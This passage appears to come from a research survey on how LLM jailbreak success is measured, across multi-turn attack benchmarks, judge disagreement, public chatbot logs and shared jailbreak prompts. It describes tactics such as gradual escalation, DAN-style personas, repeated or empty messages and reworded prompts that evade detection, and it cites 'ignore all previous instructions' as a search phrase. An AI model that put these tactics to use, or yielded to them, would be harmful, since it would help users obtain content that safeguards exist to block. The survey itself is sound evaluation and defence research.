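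The two Grok results are more directly comparable because they come from the same model and the same tests. Turning on reasoning, which makes the model work through a problem before answering, halved the success rate of multi-turn attacks. Success rates varied far more between models than between attack strategies. Averaged over all models, the rates for the five main strategies ranged from 20.04% to 29.89%, while within every strategy the most and least vulnerable models were at least 79 percentage points apart. Conley and Chang tested models without the filters and standing instructions that a finished product might add, so users of the corresponding chatbots could get different results.

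### Attempt budgets

*MT-JailBench* (Zhang and colleagues) ran five published multi-turn attacks on the same 159 HarmBench behaviours. It first used each method's original settings, which allowed up to 50 exchanges with the target model, and then gave all five the same smaller budget of ten exchanges, with at most three retries per turn and no restarts. A separate test counted an attack as successful only if three automated judges agreed, rather than just the method's own. The table gives the share of behaviours that each method elicited from GPT-5.

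| Attack method | Original budget, own judge | Small budget, own judge | Original budget, three judges | Small budget, three judges |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chain of Attack | 81.1% | 45.9% | 20.8% | 11.3% |
| FITD | 71.1% | 65.4% | 12.0% | 7.6% |
| X-Teaming | 56.6% | 31.8% | 37.7% | 25.2% |
| ActorBreaker | 35.2% | 15.1% | 25.8% | 10.7% |
| Crescendo | 24.1% | 24.8% | 19.0% | 18.3% |

The smaller budget hurt some methods much more than others. Chain of Attack fell from 81.1% to 45.9% because the new limits removed most of its chances to go back and try again when a conversation goes badly. X-Teaming, which restarts with new strategies, and ActorBreaker, which switches between story lines, each lost at least 20 percentage points. Crescendo follows one general strategy and barely changed.

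As with single messages, a fair comparison of methods therefore needs equal budgets. Zhang and colleagues also combined parts of two methods and got higher success rates than either method on 19 of 21 models.

*Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* (Nguyen, Menon and colleagues, 2026) found a larger reversal between two single-turn attacks, one that keeps rewording a request and one that wraps it in a story. On one version of Vicuna, rewording led by 32 percentage points when it could collect up to 25 replies and the story method got one. When both were limited to five replies, rewording trailed by 50 points. The researchers note that they had also reduced rewording from five parallel searches to one, so they can't say how much of the change came from the number of replies.

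The number of attempts also affects results when the attacks are fixed scripts. Song and colleagues replayed several collections of them up to ten times. On GPT-4.1-mini, with a GPT model as the judge, RedQueen's templates succeeded 58.2% of the time on one try, compared with 70.1% for MHJ's human-written scripts. Within ten tries, RedQueen's success rate rose to 93.0% and MHJ's to 82.9%. The number of replays therefore determines which collection is the harder test for this model.

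### Judges that disagree

For some methods, the judge changed Zhang and colleagues' results more than the budget did. On GPT-5, FITD's success rate fell from 71.1% by its own judge to 12.0% when all three judges had to agree. FITD lost between 59 and 69 percentage points on each of the four models tested, while Crescendo never lost more than ten. FITD and Chain of Attack both use judges that give a yes-or-no verdict, and these judges were lenient. With the small budget and all three judges required to agree, X-Teaming moved from third to first on GPT-5, Crescendo from last to second, and Chain of Attack from first to third.

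The 12.0% may be no closer to the true success rate than the 71.1%. Requiring the judges to agree can only lower a success rate, and a real success is not counted if any one judge misses it. FITD also used its own judge's verdicts during the attack. If it stopped once that judge recorded a success, a stricter judge might have made it continue until it got a more harmful reply.

*SoK* also used FITD for its escalation results and reported a 71% success rate against GPT-4o. When Zhang and colleagues tested FITD on the same model, its success rate was 86.8% with its own judge and 17.6% with three judges. A strict judge might therefore considerably reduce the reported advantage of escalation over repetition. It would probably also lower the success rates for direct and repeated requests, so some advantage could remain.

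#### What simple judges miss

Nguyen and colleagues show how a judge can score attacks incorrectly. They ran eight attacks on three models, using 50 harmful requests, and scored the results with three judges. The simplest searched each reply for stock refusal phrases and counted the attack as a success if it found none. The second was a model trained on human preferences between answers. The third was Qwen3, a general-purpose model, which assessed whether the reply refused and how specific and convincing it was.

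One attack translated the requests into languages with little training data, such as Zulu and Scots Gaelic. It succeeded 96.0% of the time according to the phrase search, 62.7% according to the trained judge and 2.7% according to Qwen3. It ranked first of the eight attacks on the first two measures and last on the third. When the researchers read the 50 selected replies from Vicuna, they found that 31 had merely translated the request back into English, which contains no refusal but doesn't help anyone do harm.

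Qwen3 labeled the story-based attack successful 37.3% of the time, while the trained judge never did, so Qwen3 was not consistently the strictest of the three judges. Nguyen and colleagues had no human labels for individual replies, so they can show that the judges disagree but usually not which one is right.

Allowing more attempts gives a judge more chances to record a false success. Suppose a judge wrongly labels 5% of harmless replies as harmful. If an attack gets ten harmless replies and needs only one success, the judge will record a false success about 40% of the time (1 − 0.95^10), assuming its errors are independent. The same researchers also sent unaltered harmful requests to Llama 2 7B, 100 times each. The phrase search marked at least one reply as a success for every request, while Qwen3 did so for half of them. Some of the replies were incoherent or off topic.

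#### The same collections under two judges

Song and colleagues found similar disagreement when they compared multi-turn collections. They replayed each collection on five models and had both Llama Guard and a GPT judge score the replies. The table gives the share of scripts that succeeded on one try against two of those models. DeepSeek 7B is a small open model, and the comparison used only the English part of SafeDialBench.

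| Collection | DeepSeek 7B, Llama Guard | DeepSeek 7B, GPT judge | GPT-4.1-mini, Llama Guard | GPT-4.1-mini, GPT judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MultiBreak | 83.3% | 26.6% | 74.8% | 80.4% |
| MHJ | 29.3% | 4.8% | 40.2% | 70.1% |
| RedQueen | 18.5% | 2.9% | 6.2% | 58.2% |
| CoSafe | 12.7% | 23.5% | 1.9% | 55.2% |
| SafeDialBench | 10.0% | 22.6% | 7.8% | 63.9% |

Against DeepSeek 7B, MHJ's scripts succeeded 29.3% of the time according to Llama Guard, ranking second of the five collections, and 4.8% of the time according to the GPT judge, ranking fourth. Against GPT-4.1-mini, the GPT judge counted more successes than Llama Guard for every collection, and nearly thirty times as many for CoSafe.

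MultiBreak came first in all four columns, but the size of its lead depends on the judge. On DeepSeek 7B, it beat the next-best collection by 54.0 percentage points with Llama Guard as the judge, which is the figure in the paper's summary, and by 3.1 points with the GPT judge. Llama Guard was also used to help select MultiBreak's scripts, which probably widened the lead.

Song and colleagues then had people label a sample of the replies to MultiBreak and compared the labels with each judge's verdicts.

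| Target model | Llama Guard agreed with people | GPT judge agreed with people |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek 7B | 77.2% | 13.4% |
| Qwen3 8B | 79.2% | 14.1% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 92.6% | 45.6% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 77.9% | 88.6% |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 79.2% | 91.3% |

Which judge is better depends on which model wrote the replies. Compared with human labels, the GPT judge missed some harmful replies from DeepSeek 7B but never called a harmless one harmful. This suggests that MHJ's 4.8% on that model is too low, although the human labels were for replies to MultiBreak, not MHJ.

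Llama Guard agreed with people on 77.2% of the same model's replies, but a judge that called every reply harmful would have agreed with them more often. The GPT judge missed 86.6% of the sample, so people must have labelled at least that share harmful. Llama Guard also wrongly flagged 60.0% of the harmless replies. Song and colleagues report Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance agreement. It is 0 when agreement is no better than chance and 1 when it is perfect. Llama Guard scored 0.145 on DeepSeek 7B and 0.827 on Llama 3.1 8B.

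Newer judges also disagreed. MultiBreak's success rate on DeepSeek 7B was 73.5% under one and 43.9% under another, neither of which had been used to build the benchmark. One of these judges agreed with the GPT judge on 91% of replies about financial crime but only 22% of those about unlicensed legal or governance advice.

### What a fixed script loses

Replays of MHJ's scripts have produced success rates from 4.8% to 88.5%, depending on the target model and the judge, whereas the red teamers succeeded in every one of the original conversations.

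The replays on Llama 3.1 8B give a rough idea of the loss. Most of the scripts had beaten specially defended versions of its close relative, Llama 3 8B. Against Llama 3.1 8B without those defences, they succeeded about half the time on one try, and here the two judges nearly agreed, at 48.8% and 51.2%. With ten tries, the rates rose to 77.5% and 81.4%. Much of the shortfall on one try was therefore bad luck with a particular reply, which a live attacker could have overcome by rephrasing or trying again. The remaining failures may come from differences between the models or from tricks that worked against only one defence.

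Other experiments suggest that adapting to replies helps. In Zhang and colleagues' strictest comparison, with the small budget and three judges, Crescendo and X-Teaming took the top two places on all four models. They are the only two of the five methods that write each message based on the conversation so far. When the researchers swapped parts between methods, how a method wrote its messages affected the results more than its rules for retrying or restarting.

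Li and colleagues similarly built and compared three versions of X-Teaming with the same limits on turns and retries. The first followed a plan fixed in advance, the second adjusted its choices using feedback, and the third let a group of model agents rethink the plan. The third version beat the first by 20 to 28 percentage points on all four target models, with 82% versus 54% on GPT-4o, for example. It also had more planning resources, so the gain isn't due to adaptation alone.

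The loss also differs between target models, which can distort rankings based on scripts. A model can get a good score just because its replies don't fit the script. Replaying the script ten times doesn't fix this if the model gives the same unexpected answer each time.

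## Attacks found in logs of public chatbot conversations

Organised tests show what people can do when a researcher gives them a goal. Researchers study what people attempt on their own by searching logs of public chatbots, mainly LMSYS-Chat-1M and WildChat.

### Two free chatbots and their users

LMSYS-Chat-1M comes from a free website where visitors could chat with one model or compare two side by side. Visitors needed no account and consented by accepting the site's terms of use (Zheng, Chiang and colleagues, 2023, *LMSYS-Chat-1M*). Almost half the conversations were with the default model, Vicuna-13B, an open model with no safety training.

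For *WildChat*, Zhao, Ren and colleagues (2024) offered free access to OpenAI's GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 on Hugging Face, a site for sharing models. Users needed no account, but before chatting they had to agree to the collection and release of their conversations and then confirm their agreement.

| | LMSYS-Chat-1M | WildChat |
|---|---|---|
| Period | April to August 2023 | April 2023 to April 2024 |
| Conversations | 1,000,000 | 1,039,785 |
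| IP addresses (a rough count of users) | 210,479 | 204,736 |
| Models | 25, open and closed | GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 |
| Average turns per conversation | 2.0 | 2.5 |

*User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues* (Liu, Zhang and Choi, 2025) describes LMSYS users as mostly testing models and WildChat users as mostly getting daily tasks done. Neither group is typical of chatbot users. Jin, Liu and colleagues (2024), who built the search tool *JailbreakHunter*, expect more jailbreak attempts on anonymous services like these than on ChatGPT itself.

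Zheng and colleagues found large groups of LMSYS messages built on the same template and suspect that someone submitted them by script. One common template asks the model to say something toxic as a member of a named group, so part of this "in-the-wild" log may come from safety testing.

### How researchers find attacks in a log

The logs don't record what users intended, so researchers have to infer it. The easiest way is to run a toxicity classifier, a program that scores text for things like insults, threats and sexual content. Zheng and colleagues ran OpenAI's moderation tool on every message. They counted a conversation as an "attempt" if the tool flagged any user message and as a "success" if it flagged any reply. The tool flagged at least one message in about 5% of conversations, and it flagged sexual content in 62% of those.

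On this count, Vicuna-13B had 15,925 attempts and 13,463 successes, while Meta's Llama-2-13B-chat had 831 and 53. The models certainly differed in safety, but they also attracted different users. The tool flagged user messages in 23% of conversations with the larger Vicuna-33B and in only 3% of those with Llama 2. Zeng, Hasan and He (2026) studied the log's 777,453 English conversations in *How User-AI Mistreatment Occurs and Matters in Conversational Systems?* They found that models differed much more in how often users' first messages were harassing, before the model had written anything, than in how often later ones were.

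Researchers can also search for known jailbreak wording. Zhao and colleagues looked for seven prompts that circulate online and found 9,845 uses in WildChat, many of them by the same people. The most common prompt appeared 3,903 times from 211 IP addresses. Zeng and colleagues searched LMSYS for typical phrases, such as orders to ignore all previous instructions. They found 6,403 such messages, 0.43% of the total, but only 2,199 different texts.

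Searching for particular wording and screening for toxicity find largely different messages. OpenAI's tool flagged only 38.6% of the messages that matched Zeng and colleagues' full list of patterns, even though the list also covers insults, threats and sexual demands. An order to ignore instructions, for example, may contain nothing toxic.

Having people read the messages is the most reliable way to find attacks, but it limits the size of the sample. In *ToxicChat*, Lin, Wang and colleagues (2023) labelled 10,166 first messages to the Vicuna chatbot and judged 1.75% to be jailbreak attempts. They then tested four existing toxicity detectors on the messages. Three, including OpenAI's, caught 1.2% to 10.5% of the jailbreaks. The fourth caught 60.5%, but only about one in sixteen of the messages it flagged was toxic.

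### The analysis of 2.2 million conversations

*Mass-Scale Analysis of In-the-Wild Conversations Reveals Complexity Bounds on LLM Jailbreaking* (2025) is the largest study of attacks in logs, and it depends entirely on toxicity scores. Creo, Castro Fernandez and Cebrian combined 2,224,629 conversations to test whether jailbreaks are more complex than ordinary conversation. LMSYS-Chat-1M and WildChat supplied 89% of the conversations. The rest came from ShareGPT, a site where people posted their ChatGPT conversations, the OpenAssistant collection, and the 2023 and 2024 DEF CON contests.

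A conversation counted as a jailbreak attempt if the user's text scored above 0.5 for toxicity, and the attempt counted as successful if the model's text did too. This gave 36,288 successes and 73,941 failures. The remaining 2.1 million or so conversations counted as normal.

The researchers then took a sample of 103,981 conversations and calculated 12 measures of complexity. These included the length of messages, the variety of their vocabulary, how far a computer could compress them, and how well a small language model could predict them. To compare two groups, they used Cliff's delta. If X is a random value from one group and Y a random value from the other, then

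δ = P(X > Y) − P(X < Y)

Delta is 0 if neither group tends to have higher values, and 1 if every value in the first group is higher than every value in the second. Creo and colleagues treat anything between −0.15 and 0.15 as negligible. Across 36 comparisons (12 measures for each of the three pairs of groups), the mean delta was 0.016. Ignoring ties, this means that a randomly chosen value from the first group is higher than one from the second 50.8% of the time.

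The mean makes the groups look more alike than they are, because positive and negative differences cancel out. Three comparisons exceeded the 0.15 threshold, all between successful jailbreaks and normal conversations. Successful jailbreaks had longer messages (0.20), a less varied vocabulary (−0.18) and a lower compression measure (−0.16), but these three deltas average only −0.05. Even the largest of these differences is small, since a delta of 0.20 means that the jailbreak message is longer about 60% of the time.

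#### The fall in toxic replies

Creo and colleagues also looked for changes over time, using WildChat because its dated conversations span a long period. Replies became less toxic in June 2023 (δ = −0.217) and stayed that way, while users' messages changed little. Creo and colleagues attribute the drop to updates to OpenAI's models, as do Zhao and colleagues, who point to an update on 27 June.

At almost the same time, WildChat's GPT-4 service ran out of budget and had no traffic from July to October 2023, so GPT-3.5 answered everyone. *RAW* (Kireyev, 2026), a study of how users react to refusals, reports that the early GPT-4 refused about 4% of first messages with some sign of risk, while the June 2023 version of GPT-3.5 refused about 9%. The two models did not receive the same messages, but some of the fall may have come from the switch to GPT-3.5 rather than from better safeguards.

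### Is there a ceiling on complexity?

Creo and colleagues conclude that users are "stuck" at a level of complexity not much higher than in normal conversation. They argue that this is evidence against an arms race between attackers and developers. The data do not support such a strong conclusion.

The study's measures describe wording, but a clever attack can use simple words. For example, a player in the password game can ask in one short sentence for a poem whose lines spell out the password. The largest differences in the study were between the two DEF CON contests, which drew similar people but set different tasks. The measures may therefore depend more on the task than on the attacker's skill.

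A bigger problem is that the sorting rule ignores what the user was trying to do, so it puts many conversations in the wrong group. The table gives hypothetical examples and the label each would probably get.

| Conversation | What actually happened | Label under the rule |
|---|---|---|
| A user swears at the chatbot, which apologises | Nobody attempted a jailbreak | Failed jailbreak |
| A user starts a sexual role-play with a model that has no safeguards, and it joins in | There was no safeguard to get past | Successful jailbreak |
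| A user politely works towards weapon instructions, and the model gives them in neutral language | The jailbreak succeeded | Normal |
| A user pastes in an obscene jailbreak prompt, and the model gives weapon instructions in neutral language | The jailbreak succeeded | Failed jailbreak |

Cases like the second are probably common, because much of the flagged content is sexual and much of the LMSYS traffic went to Vicuna. The third case matters most for the claimed ceiling. Skilled attackers often avoid alarming language, and the rule counts them as normal users when they do. The study's finding of little sophistication therefore comes from a sample that leaves out many of the attacks most likely to be sophisticated. The third case also contradicts the researchers' definition of a jailbreak as any conversation that produces harmful content, whatever the user intended.

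The study also could not detect an attack whose complexity comes from how it develops over several turns. Most of the measures score one message at a time, and the two coherence measures compare only neighbouring messages. If a user moves slowly from chemistry homework to explosives, each message may look simple and differ little from the one before.

Creo and colleagues also argue for a ceiling on the grounds that none of their measures followed a power law, a distribution in which extreme values remain fairly common. This doesn't imply a ceiling, because many other distributions, such as the exponential, also have no maximum. Extreme values are rarer in those distributions, but a rare attack can still do a lot of damage if other people copy it.

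The study shows that users who write toxic messages don't, on average, write in a noticeably more complicated way than other users. This is useful evidence about ordinary misuse, but it is little evidence about the best attacks users have come up with.

#### Why 33% is not an attack success rate

The 36,288 successes are 33% of the 110,229 supposed jailbreaks, but this is not a reliable success rate per conversation because both of the rule's counts are wrong. Many of the 110,229 conversations were not jailbreak attempts, and many real attempts are missing. A "success" only means that the model wrote something toxic, whether or not it gave the user what they asked for.

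The rule could underestimate or overestimate the success rate. For example, a log might contain 100 real attempts, of which 40 succeed, so the true rate is 40%. The rule misses 30 polite attempts, 20 of them successful, and wrongly includes 130 other conversations. If users insult the model in those 130 and ten get a toxic reply, the measured rate is 30 out of 200, or 15%. If the 130 are sexual role-play with unprotected models and 110 get a toxic reply, the measured rate is 130 out of 200, or 65%.

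Even with perfect labels, a success rate pooled across models would depend heavily on which models people used. Zheng and colleagues' counts give about 84 successes per 100 attempts for Vicuna-13B and about 6 for Llama-2-13B-chat. If users shifted from one model to the other, the pooled rate would change even if attackers and safeguards stayed the same.

### Tactics mined from single messages

*WildTeaming at Scale* (2024) gives a very different impression of the same two logs. It reports 5,688 distinct groups of tactics, found in a search for tricks that users had invented.

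The researchers began with conversations that OpenAI's moderation tool had flagged, and kept only those with a single turn. They sent each user message to Tulu2-7B, a model with light safety training, and kept the roughly 16,850 messages that drew a harmful reply. They read around 200 of these and listed 35 tactics by hand. GPT-4 then went through all the messages, marking known tactics and proposing new ones, and a program grouped the tactics with similar definitions. The new tactics included putting a content warning before the harmful material and disguising harm as humour.

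GPT-4 found an average of 6.26 tactics per message from the logs. The averages for three automated attack methods were between 3.9 and 4.7. Jailbreak prompts that people had shared online averaged 6.57.

Much of the gap between the 5,688 groups found in the logs and the 162 found in one automated method's attacks comes from sample size, because the researchers had only 400 of the automated attacks. Those attacks had slightly more groups per message than the logs (0.41 against 0.34), but this comparison favors the smaller sample, since new tactics get rarer as a sample grows. The logged messages were also selected for success, as in most curated collections, because each had to work on Tulu2-7B.

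*WildTeaming at Scale* and Creo and colleagues can both be right, because the first compared the number of tricks in users' attacks and automated attacks, while the second compared the wording of toxic and ordinary conversations. A message can combine a character, a fictional setting and a required format in plain language. Many harmless requests for stories do the same, but *WildTeaming at Scale* did not count "tactics" in those. Long messages also have room for more tricks, which fits Creo and colleagues' finding that successful jailbreaks had longer messages.

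Copying also helps explain the results. Someone who pastes in a prompt with six tactics may not have thought of any of them, so a log can contain elaborate attacks even if most of the people who sent them have little skill.

### Attacks that run over several turns

*WildTeaming at Scale* covered only single-turn conversations, so it could not find tactics that depend on an earlier reply. Jin and colleagues' JailbreakHunter lets a researcher filter and read whole conversations. One expert used it to look for WildChat conversations in which the model first refused a flagged request and later wrote something harmful. The filter required a short first reply containing a word or phrase such as "sorry" or "cannot", followed by a flagged reply in a later turn. It found 503 of the more than 500,000 conversations in the version of the log used, or about 0.1%.

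The expert read some of these conversations and found very simple methods. One user sent exactly the same prompt again, and it worked the second time. Others reminded the model to stay in character whenever it started to refuse.

A different expert found a conversation with GPT-4 in the LMSYS log that was closer to the gradual attacks in curated collections. The user set up a sexual story in the second turn and kept giving instructions. The moderation tool began to flag GPT-4's replies in the sixth turn, but did not flag the user's message in that turn. The conversation belonged to a group of 28 with similar wording, 25 of which had flagged replies.

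These cases show that multi-turn attacks happen in real use, but not how common they are. The filter that found 503 conversations required an early refusal, so it would miss attacks that the chatbot didn't refuse early on. Zeng and colleagues' results suggest that openly coercive users tend to be coercive from the start. Jailbreak phrases, aggressive demands and false claims of authority appeared in 1.14% of first messages, 0.53% of second messages and 0.74% of twelfth messages. But a list of phrases can't detect polite escalation, and none of these studies measured how often users try it.

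### What users do after a refusal

Most real users stop after a refusal, at least in that conversation, whereas attackers in curated attacks usually continue. Kireyev studied 13 combinations of model and log, using English conversations in which OpenAI's moderation tool found some sign of risk in the first message. The models refused 22,242 of these first messages, and users wrote again after only 3,046 of those refusals. A language model then sorted the second messages by type. Combining these figures gives the following breakdown.

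| What the user did next in the same conversation | Share of refused conversations |
|---|---|
| Sent nothing more | 86.3% |
| Repeated or reworded the request | 6.9% |
| Tried a jailbreak tactic or threatened the model | 2.3% |
| Sent an empty message | 1.8% |
| Changed the subject, complained, thanked the model or did something else | 2.6% |

Among users who continued after a refusal, leaving out empty messages, 58% tried the same request again and about 20% tried a jailbreak tactic or something similar. When the first message was answered, 6.5% of second messages used such tactics. This doesn't prove that refusals provoke jailbreaks, because people whose first message was refused may have been more determined from the start.

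Almost all the empty messages were sent to one model, an early GPT-3.5, where they made up 41% of the messages after a refusal. An empty message makes the model produce another reply, and in a spot check, that reply often contained what the model had just refused to write.

Many conversations end after one turn even without a refusal, so Kireyev also estimated how many users left because of the refusal. The method relies on randomness in models' replies. For example, one request for a cartoon story appears word for word in ten conversations, and GPT-4 Turbo refused it nine times and answered it once. Kireyev compared what users did after near-identical messages, adjusting statistically for content, to separate the effect of the refusal from the effect of the request.

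In seven of the 13 combinations, a refusal made users less likely to continue, by 3 to 17 percentage points. The other six showed no clear effect. The drop was 17.4 points for the original GPT-4 and 9.8 points for a version from January 2024. The size of the drop also depended on who was using the model. For one version of GPT-4o, it was 7.6 points in general WildChat traffic and 2.9 points in a sample chosen to contain more risky messages.

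However, users who leave a conversation after a refusal have not necessarily given up. For the three largest groups of WildChat conversations, Kireyev paired refused messages with very similar ones that the model had answered. In 77% to 84% of the pairs, both messages came from the same IP address, so many people were evidently sending almost the same message in several conversations. In one pair, a user pasted the same well-known jailbreak prompt into two conversations, left the one where the model refused, and continued the one where it answered. If each conversation were studied alone, these would be counted as one failure by someone who gave up and one success on the first try.

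Users may also switch to another service, which a single chatbot's logs cannot record. In *Beyond the Single Turn* (2026), an interview study about mental health conversations, one person described switching to Google's Gemini after ChatGPT refused their requests, while others came to accept being refused. These people were looking for support, but an attacker could switch just as easily.

Persistent users therefore seem to rely mainly on repetition, either in the same conversation or in a new one. In *SoK*'s controlled experiments, repetition within a conversation helped far less than gradual escalation. Repeating a request in a new conversation may work better than those results suggest, because the model's earlier refusal is no longer in the context. However, such retries are closer to the repeated independent tries that ASR@N measures than to a multi-turn attack.

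Some users encourage the model when it cooperates with a jailbreak. Liu and colleagues found that many of the LMSYS messages praising a reply came from such conversations. The polite thanks in MultiBreak's scripts are therefore somewhat realistic, as long as the model has actually complied.

### Newer logs and companies' own records

The larger version of WildChat, WildChat-4.8M, runs to the end of July 2025, and Kireyev's study includes conversations with GPT-4.1-mini from the dataset's last few months. Researchers studying attacks need the restricted edition, because the open one leaves out conversations that the moderation tool flagged.

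The later data also have problems. *Adopt ≠ Adapt* (2026), a study of how people's use of chatbots changes over time, found huge spikes in daily conversations and IP addresses. It used only the data from before September 2024, to avoid most of the traffic that did not look like conversation. Kireyev's 20,690 risky conversations with GPT-4.1-mini came from 1,017 IP addresses, so a few heavy users could strongly affect the results for that model.

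Companies have much larger logs of their own products. *Adopt ≠ Adapt* also analysed conversations with Microsoft's Bing Copilot, but the researchers could not release them, so they repeated their analyses on WildChat so that others could check that part of the work. Outside researchers who want to read real attacks depend on logs from a few free research services, and neither LMSYS-Chat-1M nor WildChat-4.8M covers any model released after July 2025.

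## Attacks shared in online communities, and surveys of users

Some users publish their jailbreaks on forums and chat servers, where researchers can collect them without searching millions of ordinary conversations. But researchers have to survey users to find out how many attempt jailbreaks and why.

### The first year of shared prompts

In *Do Anything Now*, Shen, Chen and colleagues (2023) collected 15,140 prompts that people shared in the year after ChatGPT's release. The prompts came from three Reddit forums, six Discord servers, three prompt-sharing websites and two existing datasets. The researchers counted 1,405 as jailbreaks, mostly because the people who posted them had labelled them as such.

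The study is named after the best-known kind of jailbreak, DAN ("do anything now"), which tells ChatGPT to play a character who has no rules. Other jailbreaks claim that a developer mode has switched off the model's restrictions, or set the conversation in an invented world. Many combine several such tricks. The jailbreaks averaged 555 tokens (words or parts of words), about one and a half times the length of the non-jailbreak prompts. Most were similar in meaning to ordinary prompts for games and stories, which also ask the model to play a character.

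Most accounts that shared jailbreaks (632 of 803) did so only once, but 28 kept posting for more than 100 days. The most active one refined and shared 36 prompts over about eight months.

Shen and colleagues sorted the jailbreaks into 131 groups with similar wording. They call these groups "communities", although each is a set of texts, not people. About nine in ten groups had fewer than nine prompts. These small groups lasted 42 days on average, while the 11 largest lasted 208. They suggest that people keep spreading the prompts that work, which is plausible, but a group with more posts will also tend to cover a longer period by chance.

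Public collections can miss attacks or find them late. One group of prompts took 142 days to get from Discord to Reddit, and some Discord users asked others not to post them publicly, to avoid detection.

#### How well they worked in 2023

To test the prompts, Shen and colleagues took five from each of the 11 largest groups. They pasted each one in front of each of 390 questions on 13 topics that OpenAI's usage policy restricted, and sent every combination five times. The table shows how often the March 2023 version of GPT-3.5 answered the questions on some of these topics.

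| Topic | Question alone | Question with a shared prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Fraud | 0.7% | 63.2% |
| Illegal activity | 5.3% | 51.7% |
| Malware | 8.7% | 64.0% |
| Pornography | 76.7% | 83.8% |
| Financial advice | 80.0% | 74.6% |
| Political lobbying | 96.7% | 89.6% |
| All 13 topics | 41.0% | 68.5% |

The overall rate of 68.5% overstates the prompts' effect, since GPT-3.5 answered 41.0% of the time without them. They made the largest difference on the six topics where the model answered plain questions least often, raising the average from about 9% to 60%. On topics like political lobbying, they slightly reduced the success rate. One prompt gave the model a character whose only purpose was to satisfy men's desires, and the character declined to write campaign emails because they didn't serve that purpose. Its author evidently wrote it for something other than the researchers' questions.

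The prompts worked almost as well on the June 2023 version of GPT-3.5 (67.1%) but much worse on the November version (10.3%). The November version answered 41.6% of the questions when they were asked without a jailbreak, about four times as many as with one. It also refused to do a harmless sum when the researchers added one of the failed prompts. They suspect that OpenAI had added a safeguard that recognised the prompts themselves.

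The researchers easily weakened this safeguard by having software reword the prompts or add typing errors, which raised the average success rate to between 27% and 39%, depending on the method. A model that does well on old shared prompts because it recognises them can therefore still be vulnerable to new versions of them. Detectors trained on old prompts may have the same problem.

Popularity was also a poor guide to how often a prompt worked. Shen and colleagues tested 129 prompts from the smaller groups on the March version, and these succeeded 64.4% of the time, nearly as often as the popular ones.

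### Why people mostly share single messages

A shared jailbreak has to work for a stranger who pastes it into a new chat. A conversation seldom does, because its later messages depend on replies that the stranger's chatbot may not give. Fixed scripts have the same weakness. The stranger also has to copy several messages in the right order. A single message like DAN can be reused with any question, while a conversation that gradually steers a chatbot towards one request is useful only for that request.

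The way researchers collect shared attacks adds to the imbalance. Shen and colleagues used software to extract text that people had posted in a standard format for sharing prompts. Advice such as "start with something mild and build up" describes a multi-turn attack but contains no prompt to extract.

People do use gradual methods. Inie, Stray and Derczynski (2023), in *Summon a Demon and Bind It*, interviewed 28 people who attacked language models, mostly as a hobby, in December 2022 and January 2023. One had tried repeatedly to get a model to explain how to turn the whole world into paper clips. He began by asking how to get more paper clips and then kept raising the number. Others regenerated the model's reply to the same message, or started a new conversation when the old one had gone wrong. People can describe these habits to others but can't easily put them into one prompt.

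A shared message can also be the start of a longer attack. The DAN prompt warns the model that the user will correct it if it drops the character, so its author expected to need more than one turn. Some users in the WildChat log reminded the model to stay in character whenever it began to refuse. A collection of prompts contains only the opening message of such a conversation.

Newer communities share both single-prompt and multi-turn jailbreaks. *Blind Compliance* (Ackles and Whitson, 2026) reports that jailbreaks that give the model a new identity usually come either as one structured prompt or as a series of turns that gradually weakens the model's defences, and that hobbyists are among the main people who write and spread them. One Reddit forum for jailbreaking Anthropic's Claude has 37,000 weekly visitors and 148 weekly contributions, or about 250 visitors for each contribution. Most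 visitors evidently read without posting, so the number of shared prompts is a poor measure of how many people use them.

#### Conversations posted as screenshots

People share whole conversations when they want others to read them rather than repeat them. *RICoTA* (Choi, Jeong and colleagues, 2025) used 609 screenshots that members of a South Korean forum posted of their chats with Luda. Luda, a chatbot with the character of a female college student, became popular in early 2021, almost two years before ChatGPT. Three people labelled each conversation by the user's apparent purpose.

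| Apparent purpose | Conversations |
|---|---|
| Casual conversation, no test | 300 |
| Technical test | 109 |
| Seeing how Luda reacts to social issues | 70 |
| Treating Luda as a sexual object or "taming" her | 59 |
| Hate speech or sexual harassment | 51 |
| Getting private information | 20 |

About half of the conversations were not tests, and many of the others had little in common with a request for dangerous instructions. The labels are uncertain because the three people who assigned them agreed only moderately. GPT-4 did much worse when Choi and colleagues asked it to choose among the same six purposes, matching the human label 38% of the time and often mistaking casual conversations for tests. GPT-5 made the opposite mistake in the Italian student challenge, where it missed attacks.

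### PrompTrend's low success rates

Gasmi, Guesmi and colleagues (2025) report success rates of only a few percent in *PrompTrend*, a newer study of shared attacks. They monitored Reddit, GitHub, Discord, X and security forums from January to May 2025, removed near-duplicates, and tested the remaining 198 items on nine commercial models from OpenAI and Anthropic. X does not appear among the sources in their results.

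| Source | Items | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Discord | 85 | 2.8% |
| Reddit | 62 | 2.1% |
| Security forums | 15 | 1.7% |
| GitHub | 36 | 1.3% |

To get these rates, Gasmi and colleagues applied 71 changes to each item, such as translating it, encoding it, padding it with harmless text or adding an emotional appeal. They then calculated the share of all these versions, across all nine models, that produced clearly harmful content. The rates therefore don't measure the chance that a prompt from Discord or Reddit works when someone pastes it into a chatbot. An attacker needs only one version that works, but an item that worked in two of its 71 versions on every model would score just 2.8%.

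The way the researchers sent the items probably lowered the rates further. A prompt like DAN contains no harmful request until a user adds one. Shen and colleagues added a question to every prompt, while Gasmi and colleagues describe sending only the altered item. This may partly explain why 44.9% of the replies were ambiguous or only partly compliant, which did not count as success. Gasmi's team also sent one message at a time and doesn't explain how it handled shared conversations, so any multi-turn attacks among the 198 items were presumably cut short or merged into a single message.

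Some of the study's figures also conflict. Testing 198 items in 71 versions on nine models takes 126,522 tests, but the researchers report 199,368 and attribute the difference to retries. The larger number is exactly 312 × 71 × 9, and they had 312 items before removing duplicates. They probably tested all 312, so widely copied attacks would have counted more than once.

In another part of the paper, the success rate is 11.3% for items the researchers scored as low risk and 16.9% for those they scored as moderate risk. No item scored higher, so these two rates can't average out to the overall 2.0%. They are based on 22,152 tests, which is exactly 312 × 71. The numbers would fit if a version counted as a success here when it worked on at least one of the nine models.

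Gasmi and colleagues think Discord's attacks did best because its users can refine them together in live chat. The evidence for this is weak. The 71 versions of each item are not independent tests, so the comparison between the sites depends on 85 Discord items and 36 GitHub items. The items also differed in kind, with psychological tricks most common on Discord and technical ones on GitHub. Discord's items did better against Anthropic's models (3.9%) than OpenAI's (1.6%), while GitHub's did better against OpenAI's (1.8%) than Anthropic's (0.9%).

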